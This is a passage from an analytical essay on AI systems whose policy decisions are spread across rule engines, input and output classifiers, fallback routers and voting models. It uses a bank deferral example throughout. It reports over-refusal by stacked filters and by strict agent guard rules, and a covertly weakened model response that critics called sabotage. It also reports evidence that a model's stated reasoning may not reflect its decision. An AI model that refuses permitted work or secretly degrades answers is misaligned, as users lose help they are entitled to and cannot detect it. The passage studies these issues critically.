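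Mondl and colleagues interpret the figure as violations of the parts of the policy that Hong's team never coded. Some of it probably does reflect such violations, since the agent might well have skipped steps that nothing forced it to take. But other details suggest that the rules were too strict, or that the system misjudged the facts.

- The rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. A rule set that stops nearly every write would make the agent useless for that work unless the agent could change its behaviour in response.
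- The two rules that fired most often forbid writing until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. According to comments in the Cedar code, Hong's tools already include such a confirmation step. If the recorded runs contain confirmations that the new system failed to recognise, many of the blocks are false alarms.
- Some rules go further than the policy. Where the policy asks the agent to confirm that a duplicate entry is intended, the Cedar rule forbids duplicates altogether. An instruction to retrieve only what is needed became a limit of 50 records per query.
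- The other 82 blocked runs involved no attempt to write anything. Mondl and colleagues state that their system cannot block such runs, although several of their rules do apply to reading records.

In Hong's results, the agent completed about 67% of the guarded tasks correctly, or roughly 200 of 300. The Cedar rules let only 133 runs through. If these are the same runs, the rules must have blocked at least about 67 that ended with the right result, so strict enforcement would have interrupted a lot of successful work. Those runs may still have broken the policy, because an agent can enter the correct dose without asking for confirmation.

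The study cannot settle the matter because it measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agent remained useful. Because the study replayed old runs, the agent also could not respond to a block by asking for the missing confirmation. Someone who knows the policy would have to read a sample of the 167 runs and judge each one. The bank would face the same task if it translated its lending manual automatically and found that the new engine refused half the deferrals its staff had been granting.

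### Stated reasoning as an explanation

A guard's written reasoning explains its verdict only if that reasoning produced the verdict. For example, a guard might write, "The policy requires documents above $500. The request is for $620 and has none. Decline." This would seem to answer the customer's question even if the guard had declined for another reason.

Research on language models gives reason to doubt that a model's reasoning always determines its answer. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, including work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models reached the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that a model's internal activity could encode the final answer before the reasoning began. In such cases the reasoning may be a sound argument and still play no part in the decision.

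Mendi and Bent studied a model, Qwen3-8B, that had to decide moment by moment whether to speak in a group conversation or stay silent. The decision resembles a guard's because the right action is usually to do nothing. The model can reason in writing first or answer directly. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 1, weighting speaking and staying silent equally. A version trained to answer directly scored 0.620, and the version that reasoned scored 0.536. The reasoning version missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 8% for the direct version. Further training of the reasoning version did not close the gap.

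The comparison slightly favours the direct version, which had been trained on this decision, whereas the model that scored 0.536 had not. More important for auditors, the trained direct version's score fell to 0.367 when the researchers made it reason before deciding, so asking for reasons changed its decisions. If a bank ran a fast guard without reasoning and switched reasoning on only when a customer complained, the explanation would in effect come from a different decision-maker.

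Tests of faithfulness can also mislead. One common test removes the reasoning and checks whether the decision changes. In a model like this one, this also switches the model to its direct mode, so a changed decision does not prove that the content of the reasoning mattered. Mendi and Bent did find that the reasoning version's decision became detectable in its internal activity during the reasoning, whereas the direct version's was detectable from the start. This is consistent with the reasoning having contributed to the decision, but detecting a decision does not show what caused it.

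In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) defend stated reasons on other grounds. They argue that a model's reasons are useful even if produced after the fact, because accountability has always rested on the explanation an actor offers and not on hidden mental processes. They trained three models on advice that either followed or broke everyday norms of fairness, then gave them moral dilemmas. Models trained on the norm-breaking advice tended to justify concealment by appealing to self-interest, though instructions in the prompt could bring out or suppress this pattern.

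These results show that a model's reasons carry traces of its training data and instructions, which is a narrower claim than the argument makes. Those traces can lead an auditor to the people who chose the data and instructions. If the bank's guard repeatedly cited the need to protect the bank's revenue when refusing requests, a regulator could reasonably ask who had written its policy. This is useful for accountability, but it does not explain why the guard refused a particular customer's request, and the bank's managers would still have to answer for the refusal.

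### What a rule number leaves out

A policy engine's record avoids the problem of faithfulness because the rule it cites is the rule the engine ran. A record such as "Declined under rule 14: amount over $500, no documents" fully explains the step from facts to verdict, but it does not show whether the interpreter got those facts right.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a given software tool for a given task. The researchers gave identical structured facts to three kinds of judge: a set of logical rules, a conventional program with risk scores, and a language model. All three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a private file and then connecting to the internet. In this test, the kind of judge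 mattered less than having complete facts and complete rules, though 20 scenarios are too few to show that the three judges are equally good.

A rule number also doesn't show how the written policy was turned into code. Suppose the bank's lending manual requires "suitable supporting evidence" for deferrals above $500. The engineer who wrote the Cedar rule had to decide that any single document is enough, and that the limit applies to each payment rather than to the total over a year. Neither choice appears in the manual, and both affect customers. For example, the engine would accept an irrelevant document but refuse someone whose employer had confirmed the redundancy by telephone.

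Mondl and colleagues partly address this problem by labelling each Cedar rule with the policy clause or piece of software it came from, so a reviewer can compare the code with the original. At the bank, the credit-risk team could use these labels to check that the rule still means what they intended. An engineer alone might not notice a difference, because the code runs without errors either way.

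The engine and its enforcement point may also not work as designed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents. Eleven used some formal method to specify their policies, but none had formally verified the code that enforces them. McCann's proof that no action can happen without a recorded decision suggests such verification is feasible, at least for a small system.

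### Who gets to write the reliable rules

The placements that give the best evidence are also the hardest for most people to use. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 13 research papers and 14 commercial or widely used agent systems in which people write policies for agents. Where ordinary users could write rules at all, they mostly wrote them in plain language and relied on the agent to comply. Developers and administrators wrote the rules for policy engines and operating-system restrictions, which needed configuration files or special languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that the most privileged authors write the most reliably enforced rules, and that users get the least reliable kind by default.

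The reliability ranking is based on the type of mechanism, without measurements of how often each one failed, and it relies on public documentation for the commercial systems. The ranking is still plausible, and PolicyGym gives it some support, since an agent executed violations in about one in seven threat episodes even with the policy in its prompt.

Some of this inequality is desirable for a bank. Few people should be able to change its lending rules, and keeping that group small makes it easier to establish who must answer for a rule. But those people may know little about the rule's effects. Contact-centre staff hear from customers who can't get a letter from a former employer, yet at most they might be able to suggest a new sentence for the prompt. Customers have even less influence. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed 21 permission systems for agents that act on their users' behalf,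 and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

Wang and colleagues recommend automatic translation, which could let more people write rules. Staff would write a rule in plain language, a model would turn it into code, and the staff would approve the result. They also report that when a language model generated the rules for an earlier system, AgentSpec, it produced only about 71% of the rules it should have. A missing rule is harder to catch in review than a wrong one, because reviewers have to remember that it should be there. The effect of a missing rule depends on the engine's default. Mondl's rule set permits every action that no rule forbids, so the agent may take any action whose prohibition was lost in translation.

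## Policy judgement spread across filters and routers

The bank rents its language model from an outside provider, which may add its own policy components around the model. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. If either blocks the exchange, a router may pass the request to a fallback model, usually a less capable one. Even the single-model version of the bank's assistant could therefore depend on several policy judgements that nobody at the bank made.

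### From request to answer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes enough about its safeguards for readers to follow a request through them. The table covers the company's Fable models and draws on two of its documents, the developer guide *Refusals and fallback* and the help page for app users *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Point on the path | What can change the answer | What the user learns |
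|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | It blocks the request before the model writes anything | In the apps, a notice that another model has taken over; through the programming interface (API), a refusal that usually names a policy area |
| Router | It picks the fallback model by policy area, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity | The name of the model that answered |
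| Main model | It declines because of its own training or instructions | A refusal that names no classifier |
| Output classifier | It stops the answer partway through | The same notice or refusal as for a blocked request |
| Fallback model | It writes a different answer, or its own safeguards block the request too | An answer labelled with the model's name, or a final refusal |

An input classifier has to predict what the model would write. If a bank customer asks how thieves copy card details, the classifier may block the question as a request for fraud techniques, even though the model would have explained how to protect a card. *Safe responses matter* (2026) identifies this reliance on prediction as the root cause of wrongful refusals by input-side guards. *FreoStream* (2026) distinguishes such a block from excessive caution in the model, which might have given a safe answer.

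An output classifier can judge the actual reply, but it may be hard to interpret without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far.

Only a classifier's decision triggers a fallback, so another model may answer a request that a classifier blocks but not one that the main model declines. If an application shows replies as the model writes them and a classifier interrupts one, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen, so two models write one answer. If the application waits for complete replies, the fallback model starts from the beginning.

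Fallbacks also affect what a product's test scores mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that, on one set of coding tasks, 20.9% of the model's attempts triggered a safety refusal and were finished by Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the same underlying model without the extra safeguards, so the lower score measures the combined performance of two models and the filters between them.

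### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It combines additional safeguards with the same trained weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the apps sent it to Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models, but Anthropic limited how useful its answers could be and did not tell the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, since revised, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. The methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal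 activity while it ran, and adjusting a small number of its weights. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a further sentence, in which Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would weaken responses to 30% of those organisations' requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to be heavy users.

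Anyone who received a weakened answer could not tell it from an ordinary mistake. A researcher comparing models might have recorded the limit as a lack of ability, and a developer's log would have shown a normal reply from Fable 5. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the launch-day guide for developers, listed three categories of classifier refusal, none of which covered frontier AI development. Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, but it did not tell people when the policy applied to them.

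Goldman (2026) reported the reaction in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open AI models, objected to losing access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Notifying users would address the first two objections but not Howard's.

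Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives, but it now considered choosing one the wrong trade-off.

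The explanation is plausible, and it means that openness had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. But a user who sees a wrongful fallback can rephrase the request, complain or use another product, whereas one who gets a quietly weakened answer may act on it.

### What the interface reports now

When a classifier blocks a request today, the API returns an ordinary successful response with the stop reason "refusal". A category field usually names one of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other general harms. A sentence of explanation comes with it. Anthropic documents no field for the rule, the score or the words that triggered the classifier.

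According to Bricken and colleagues, refusals by a classifier and by the model both have the stop reason "refusal", and the category shows which classifier acted. This lets developers identify many classifier refusals. However, they can't safely conclude from an empty category that the model itself declined, because the current documentation says only that the refusal fits no named category.

All of this information goes to the developer. The bank's customer sees it only if the bank's software passes it on. The bank itself might not notice the refusals, because a refusal technically counts as a success and monitoring tools that count failed requests miss it.

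A classifier may block text that the customer didn't write. Anthropic's classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If the customer uploads a letter from a laboratory where they used to work, and it describes work with a dangerous virus, a biology classifier might block the request even though the customer typed only "here is my letter".

The bank's own instructions can also cause a refusal. A compliance team that wants better explanations might tell the model to write out its full reasoning in a field of every record. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes of reasoning-extraction refusals, which have no recommended fallback. The bank may still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, but the provider's policy limits which kinds of explanation the bank can collect, even if the bank's regulator might prefer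 others.

Some factors that affect an outcome never appear in the response. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5. Two people could therefore send the same words and get different treatment.

Routing can be hard to notice too. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic may send its later requests straight to that fallback model for about an hour. The responses contain no marker of a switch because no model declined those requests, so a developer has to check which model answered.

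*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) shows how easily a switch between models can go unnoticed. Yang asked several language models to judge whether to block actions proposed by AI agents. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, and in 36 of those 50, the only trace was the field naming the model. The switches were concentrated in a test set about cloud systems and infrastructure. Automatic fallback is a plausible cause, since Opus 4.8 is the fallback for cybersecurity requests flagged on Opus 5. The switch undid an analysis rule that Yang set in advance. The study's older data had no field for the model, so a similar switch there would have left no trace.

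### Five filters at 2% each

Suppose a harmless request must pass five filters, each of which wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others. The probability that it passes all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so together the filters block about 9.6% of harmless requests.

None of the five teams would see the overall error rate of 9.6% in its own results, so someone has to measure the whole system to find it. The first filter blocks 200 of 10,000 requests, the second blocks 196 of the remaining 9,800, and the fifth blocks about 184 of the 9,224 that reach it. Each team can truthfully report an error rate of 2%.

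The total depends on how far the filters' mistakes overlap. It is 2% if all five wrongly block the same requests and 10% if no two block the same request. Independence is therefore nearly the worst case for harmless users, and correlation reduces wrongful blocks.

But correlation also concentrates wrongful blocks on fewer people. Suppose a tenth of harmless requests look suspicious, perhaps because they mention fraud or drugs. Each filter wrongly blocks 20% of these and none of the others, so its overall error rate is still 2%. If the filters err independently within the suspicious group, the five together block 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of it. The total for all harmless requests falls from 9.6% to 6.7%, but someone with a legitimate reason to ask about fraud is blocked about two times out of three.

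Real filters may also interact in ways that this arithmetic leaves out. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured seven safeguards around a small language model. Their individual results, combined, suggested that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83% when all seven ran together. One likely reason is that some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what later safeguards receive.

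The test prompts came from sets that resemble harmful requests or provoke wrongful refusals, so ordinary customers would see far fewer wrongful refusals. But the researchers had set four of the seven safeguards to block just 1% of a separate collection of general instructions, and that rate poorly predicted how the whole system would treat difficult but harmless requests.

Arranging filters in a cascade reduces wrongful blocks. The first filter sends suspicious requests to a second filter instead of refusing them, so a request is blocked only if both filters flag it. If two independent filters each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, a cascade blocks 0.04% of those requests, compared with 3.96% when either filter can refuse alone. But a cascade also misses more harmful requests. If each filter misses 10% of them, the cascade misses 19%, compared with 1% when either filter can refuse alone.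 Designers therefore make the first stage of a cascade very sensitive.

Cunningham and colleagues built such a system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. In a trial that ran alongside the live service, the final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with an earlier system's refusal rate of 0.38%. These rates include correct decisions, so they don't show how many were mistakes. A cascade doesn't guarantee few refusals. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard also has two stages, and the model hit refusals in a fifth of its coding trials.

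### Arguments for and against spreading the judgement

The usual argument for using several filters is that one can catch what another misses. Yang tested this on 560 agent actions that a system should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both, but 5.2% did. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

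This is a good reason to combine different kinds of check, though Yang did not prove that the rules and the judges fail independently, and nobody in the test was trying to evade the checks. Each check also has to work well on its own. The default rules missed 53% on the cloud and infrastructure cases, which they were not designed for.

A separate filter is also quicker to correct than the model it guards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules in August with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing, and Anthropic did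 not have to retrain Fable 5.

Separate filters also avoid a single point of failure, since a fault in one does not necessarily disable the others. This works only if each filter can block a request on its own. In a strict cascade, a fault in the first stage can prevent the second from receiving a request.

The main argument against distributing policy judgement is that no component contains the whole reason for the result. Suppose a biologist asks Fable 5 about a toxin and gets a disappointing answer from Opus 5. The classifier's score crossed a threshold, a routing table matched biology to Opus 5, and Opus 5 wrote the reply. The label "biology" partly explains the switch, but not why the threshold was so low or why the reply was poor. To explain the result, someone would need the record of all three steps and Anthropic's reasons for setting them up that way.

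A classifier's threshold is also a policy choice, even though it looks like a technical setting. Anthropic acknowledges that its biology classifier blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The company accepted many wrongful blocks because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic has published this judgement, so people who disagree can ask the company to defend it.

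Many thresholds get less scrutiny. An engineer might choose one so that a filter blocks 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their experiments. This determines roughly how many people the filter will block, but not which ones. If five teams each choose a threshold this way, nobody may have decided how often the whole system should refuse a harmless request.

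Counting errors can also involve policy judgement. One of Yang's judges often recommended human review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those recommendations counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. Which figure applies to a bank depends on whether it employs anyone to do the reviews.

### How much a refusal can reveal

A detailed refusal helps an honest user correct a misunderstanding, but it can also help someone else get around the filter. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard that produces more reliable scores and can locate the relevant parts of a text can support more transparent refusals, but it could also help people probe the system or learn which fragments trigger it.

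The danger depends on which details are disclosed. Naming the policy area lets an honest user know what the problem is, but gives little help to someone testing variations. Disclosing an exact score is riskier because that person can use it to check whether each rewording comes closer to passing. Anthropic's interface reports the policy area and a general explanation, which seems a reasonable compromise for serious hazards.

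A provider can also make probing more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests refused before the model produces any output, and says this is to disrupt large-scale attempts to evade its safeguards. Because wrongly blocked users pay too, it limits these charges to biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few false positives.

When a filter refuses a request, the provider could tell the user only the policy area and give an auditor the classifier's score, threshold and version. The auditor could then check whether the filter treats some groups unfairly, without the provider publishing details that would help people evade it. The user would still need a way to contest the refusal, since correctly naming the policy area doesn't show that the classifier applied the policy correctly.

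The bank has little reason to keep its deferral rule secret. A customer who learns that requests above $500 need a letter can send one, which is what the bank wants. A few might forge a letter, but the bank can check letters without hiding the rule. It has more reason to keep the details of its fraud filter secret, because a thief who knows exactly which payments trigger a check can avoid making them. The bank can therefore explain the deferral refusal in full and give only a general reason when the fraud filter blocks a payment.

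## When every component meets its standard and the decision is still wrong

Suppose the bank's customer requests a deferral again and attaches a letter from the former employer. The bank now has three language models review such requests. Each judges whether the customer has shown hardship and whether the documents are sufficient. The policy allows a deferral only if both conditions hold.

Model A accepts the letter and finds that losing a job is a hardship. Model B also finds hardship but rejects the letter because it has no date. Model C accepts the letter but finds no hardship, because the letter mentions redundancy pay that would cover the payment.

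| | Hardship shown? | Documents sufficient? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the bank takes a majority vote on all three questions, it will record that the customer showed hardship, supplied sufficient documents and did not get the deferral. The recorded reasons contradict the outcome. Yet no model contradicted itself or misapplied the policy, and the program counted the votes correctly.

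### Voting on the conditions or on the outcome

Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts where several judges vote. For example, a defendant might be liable only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges could accept each point while a majority still rejected liability. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

The bank can remove the contradiction by counting votes at only one level. This customer gets the deferral if the bank counts votes on the conditions and applies the policy to the results, but not if it counts votes on the outcome.

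When a policy requires both conditions, voting on the conditions is always at least as favourable to the customer as voting on the outcome, because any majority that would approve the request must also accept both conditions. The reverse is true when either of two grounds is enough. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example in which the law requires a retrial if the earlier trial involved either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and a third finds neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, but neither ground has a majority, so a vote on the grounds leads to no retrial.

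The counting method also affects which mistakes the bank makes, so choosing one is a policy decision, just as setting a filter's threshold is. Suppose each model is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently. Among customers who meet both conditions, voting on the conditions wrongly refuses about 20%, and voting on the outcome wrongly refuses about 30%. Among customers who have shown hardship but sent inadequate documents, voting on the conditions wrongly approves 9.3%, and voting on the outcome wrongly approves 6.9%.

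With three models and two conditions, the methods disagree only when one model accepts both conditions and the other two each reject a different one. If each model accepts each condition independently with probability p, this happens with probability 6p⁴(1 − p)², which is at most about 13%. It would probably be rarer if all three reviewers ran on the same rented model.

### What the customer can be told

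A refusal by outcome vote may have no single reason. Model B rejected the letter and Model C rejected the claim of hardship, but a majority of the models accepted each one. If the bank writes "your documents were insufficient", it presents Model B's reason as the reason for the whole decision. It would be more accurate to tell the customer that either a dated letter or proof that the redundancy pay has run out could have changed the result, since changing either model's vote would produce a majority for approval.

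Voting on the conditions makes refusals easier to explain, because the bank can name the condition that failed. But the explanation can hide how little support a decision had. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes a court that must answer "yes" to three questions to find a defendant liable. Each judge answers "no" to a different question, so every question gets a majority for "yes" and a vote on the questions makes the defendant liable, although every judge thinks the defendant is not. If the bank added a third condition, such as being able to resume payments next month, each model could reject a different condition while the other two accepted it, and the bank would approve a deferral that all three models would have refused.

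Contradictions are harder to notice when the votes happen at different times. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes an imaginary political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes limit what the party can consistently decide in September, whatever the majority then wants. Similarly, each of the bank's logs would look correct by itself if the bank recorded hardship when it waived a late fee in March, accepted the employer's letter when it updated the customer's details in April, and refused the deferral in May.

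### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a different voting threshold cannot solve the problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions, the combined claim that both are true, and its negation. Here the propositions are "the customer has shown hardship" and "the documents are sufficient". The theorem assumes that each member's judgements are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the rest). It then places three requirements on the method of combining them:

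- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible set of such individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging the members' judgements among them makes no difference, so nobody's judgement has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No method that meets all three requirements can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Every design open to the bank therefore either fails at least one requirement or cannot guarantee judgements with all three of these properties.

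| Design | What it gives up | Result for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Deductive closure | Refusal, with findings that imply approval |
| Vote on the conditions | Systematicity | Approval, with a majority for each finding |
| Vote on the outcome only | Systematicity, and completeness after a refusal | Refusal, with no finding on either condition |
| One lead model decides | Anonymity | Whatever the lead model decides, for its own reasons |
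| Unanimous findings only | Completeness | No finding on any question, so an employee has to decide |

Giving up universal domain means ruling out some patterns of disagreement. If the bank could rank its models from most lenient to strictest in the same order on every question, the majority would always agree with the middle model, whose judgements are consistent. But Model B is stricter than Model C about documents and more lenient about hardship, so no such order exists. The bank could check past cases for such disagreements, but it couldn't guarantee that future cases would avoid them.

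The theorem does not show that contradictions are common, and it covers only yes-or-no judgements. The bank could avoid contradictions by averaging the models' probabilities, but applying cut-offs to those averages can bring them back. Suppose the averages are 70% for hardship and 70% for sufficient documents, and the two conditions are independent. Each passes a 50% cut-off, but the probability that both hold is 49%, which fails it.

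### Fair components in an unfair system

Components that do different jobs and never vote can also combine badly. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied this in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly for individual fairness, a standard that requires people who are similar for the purposes of a task to have similar chances of each result. If two customers are 0.1 apart on the similarity measure, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1.

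Small permitted differences can add up. Suppose the standard allows a filter to pass one customer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. After five independent filters like this, the first customer passes all five 59% of the time and the second 33% of the time, a difference of 26 percentage points.

The main theorem in the paper concerns tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose the bank's app has room for one message, either a credit card advert or an offer of hardship help, and the advert has priority. Two customers need help equally, so the hardship component selects each with probability 0.8. The advertising component selects the first with probability 0.1 and the second, who spends more, with probability 0.5, which is fair by the standard for advertising. The first customer therefore has a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, chance of seeing the hardship offer, and the second has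 a 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, chance. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, some individually fair components will combine unfairly, whatever rule decides between the tasks.

This also happens in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker on advertising that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly, because other advertisers were competing for the same people's attention.

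One remedy is to choose a task at random and run only its component. With equal odds, each customer would have a 40% chance of seeing the hardship offer. This is fair, but it would leave one customer worse off than before and the other no better off. If the bank chose the hardship task four times out of five, each customer's chance would be 64%, but the advertising team's component would run only one time in five.

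Components that seem unfair can also form a fair system. If one reviewer approves Ann 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time, and another does the reverse, sending each request to a reviewer chosen at random gives both customers a 60% chance of approval. Testing each component separately therefore cannot establish whether the whole system is fair.

A survey published later that year, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), contrasts fairness with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an analysis can reveal about any individual. Privacy guarantees weaken gradually as components are combined, so engineers can design each one separately. The survey concludes that existing definitions of fairness combine poorly and that researchers need definitions that combine better.

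### Lending components that pass their checks

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the bank Santander's AI lab, applied this concern to lending. The researchers simulated 200 credit components assessing two groups of applicants with the same true creditworthiness. One group had short or sparse credit records ("thin files"), so estimates of their creditworthiness were more uncertain (0.65 against 0.30 on the simulation's scale).

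Each component deducts from an applicant's score a penalty equal to the uncertainty multiplied by a caution setting. At a setting of 0.3, about where the simulation started, the penalty is 0.195 for thin-file applicants and 0.09 for the others. At a setting of 1, the penalties would be 0.65 and 0.30. All the components adjust this setting in response to the same signal about the bank's loan losses, so they become more cautious together and the difference between the two groups' penalties grows.

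Each component was checked only for whether it gave applicants with the same adjusted score the same decision, and every component passed throughout. The whole system was judged by the difference between the groups' approval rates, with a limit of 0.05 that the researchers chose for the simulation. Over 400 steps, that difference grew from 0.05 to 0.41. When a monitor tracked the overall difference, restricted some components and corrected others, it stayed at about 0.052.

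All of this evidence is simulated. The components were simple formulas, not language models, and the researchers used no lending data. The monitor could also see the exact difference without delay, which a real bank could not. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state that they claim only the mechanism and that the size of the effect will not carry over to real lending.

The mechanism depends less on having many components than the paper's title suggests. A single component with the same penalty would also pass the check and disadvantage thin-file applicants, because the check begins after the penalty has lowered their scores. If similarity is measured by true creditworthiness, that component would fail Dwork and Ilvento's test, since equally creditworthy people would have different chances. The simulation therefore mainly shows a weak standard for each component, while the message slot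 shows a fault that appears only when components are combined. The shared signal matters because it makes every component stricter at once. In both cases, the bank would find the problem by comparing results for the whole system, which fair-lending law may also examine.

### When no individual is responsible

A faulty combination can also leave nobody responsible for the result, even though several people's actions led to it. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They define a person as responsible for an outcome if that person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made contributing less likely. Porter and colleagues use the same causal test.

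Models lack the required agency, so suppose three employees review requests instead. The bank grants deferrals for job loss, illness or bereavement. Each employee accepts a different ground and rejects the other two. If the bank decides each ground by majority vote, it refuses a customer whom all three employees would have helped. Da Silva (2024) writes in *Responsibility Gaps* that in cases like this, each voter can deny responsibility by pointing to a consistent set of votes, and that the people affected may find nobody to blame.

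Braham and van Hees reply that each voter could have voted strategically. An employee who accepted only the job loss could have voted "yes" on all three grounds to make a refusal less likely. If that was a reasonable option, all three are responsible and there is no void. But the bank presumably wants its reviewers to report what they find, and if their duty of honesty rules out strategic votes, there is still a void.

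A void can also arise from false but justified beliefs. In the original refusal, each team may have had good reason to think another would ask customers for missing documents. Braham and van Hees consider such voids unusual in committees, but admit this is less reassuring in other settings.

Whether there is a void also depends on how responsibility is defined. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) counts a person as responsible only if, at some point, that person could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose employees A, B and C vote simultaneously, and B and C vote to refuse. Neither B nor C could have guaranteed approval regardless of how the others voted, so nobody is responsible under this definition. Under Braham and van Hees's definition, B and C are both responsible, provided that voting to approve was a reasonable option.

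The order of voting can change who is responsible even when the votes and the result stay the same. If A approves, B refuses and C then refuses, knowing the earlier votes, C decides the case and is responsible on Naumov and Tao's definition. If B and C refuse first, A's approval changes nothing, and nobody ever had the power to secure approval. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) argues, using an example of three factories that together kill fish, that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst design for individual responsibility. Deciding in turn still leaves nobody responsible for some outcomes.

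Two theorems show what it would take to exclude such outcomes. Naumov and Tao proved that a yes-or-no process in which everyone knows the earlier decisions has no gaps if and only if every possible path includes a point where someone can guarantee either result. Braham and van Hees proved that if a process never produces voids and always makes the responsible people responsible for the same features of the outcome, it must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome. Without a dictator, the bank has to accept either voids or divided responsibility, in which one manager answers for the finding on hardship and another for the finding on documents. Braham and van Hees prefer divided responsibility, although it lets people argue about their shares of the blame.

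### Responsibility for choosing the combination

An obvious reply is that whoever chose how to combine the parts is responsible. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question alone or give it to a committee of three. No single committee member controls the result, but the dean could have decided either way and is responsible for whatever the committee does. List likewise includes policy makers and institutional designers among those who may be responsible for what an organisation does, if they played their roles knowingly and voluntarily.

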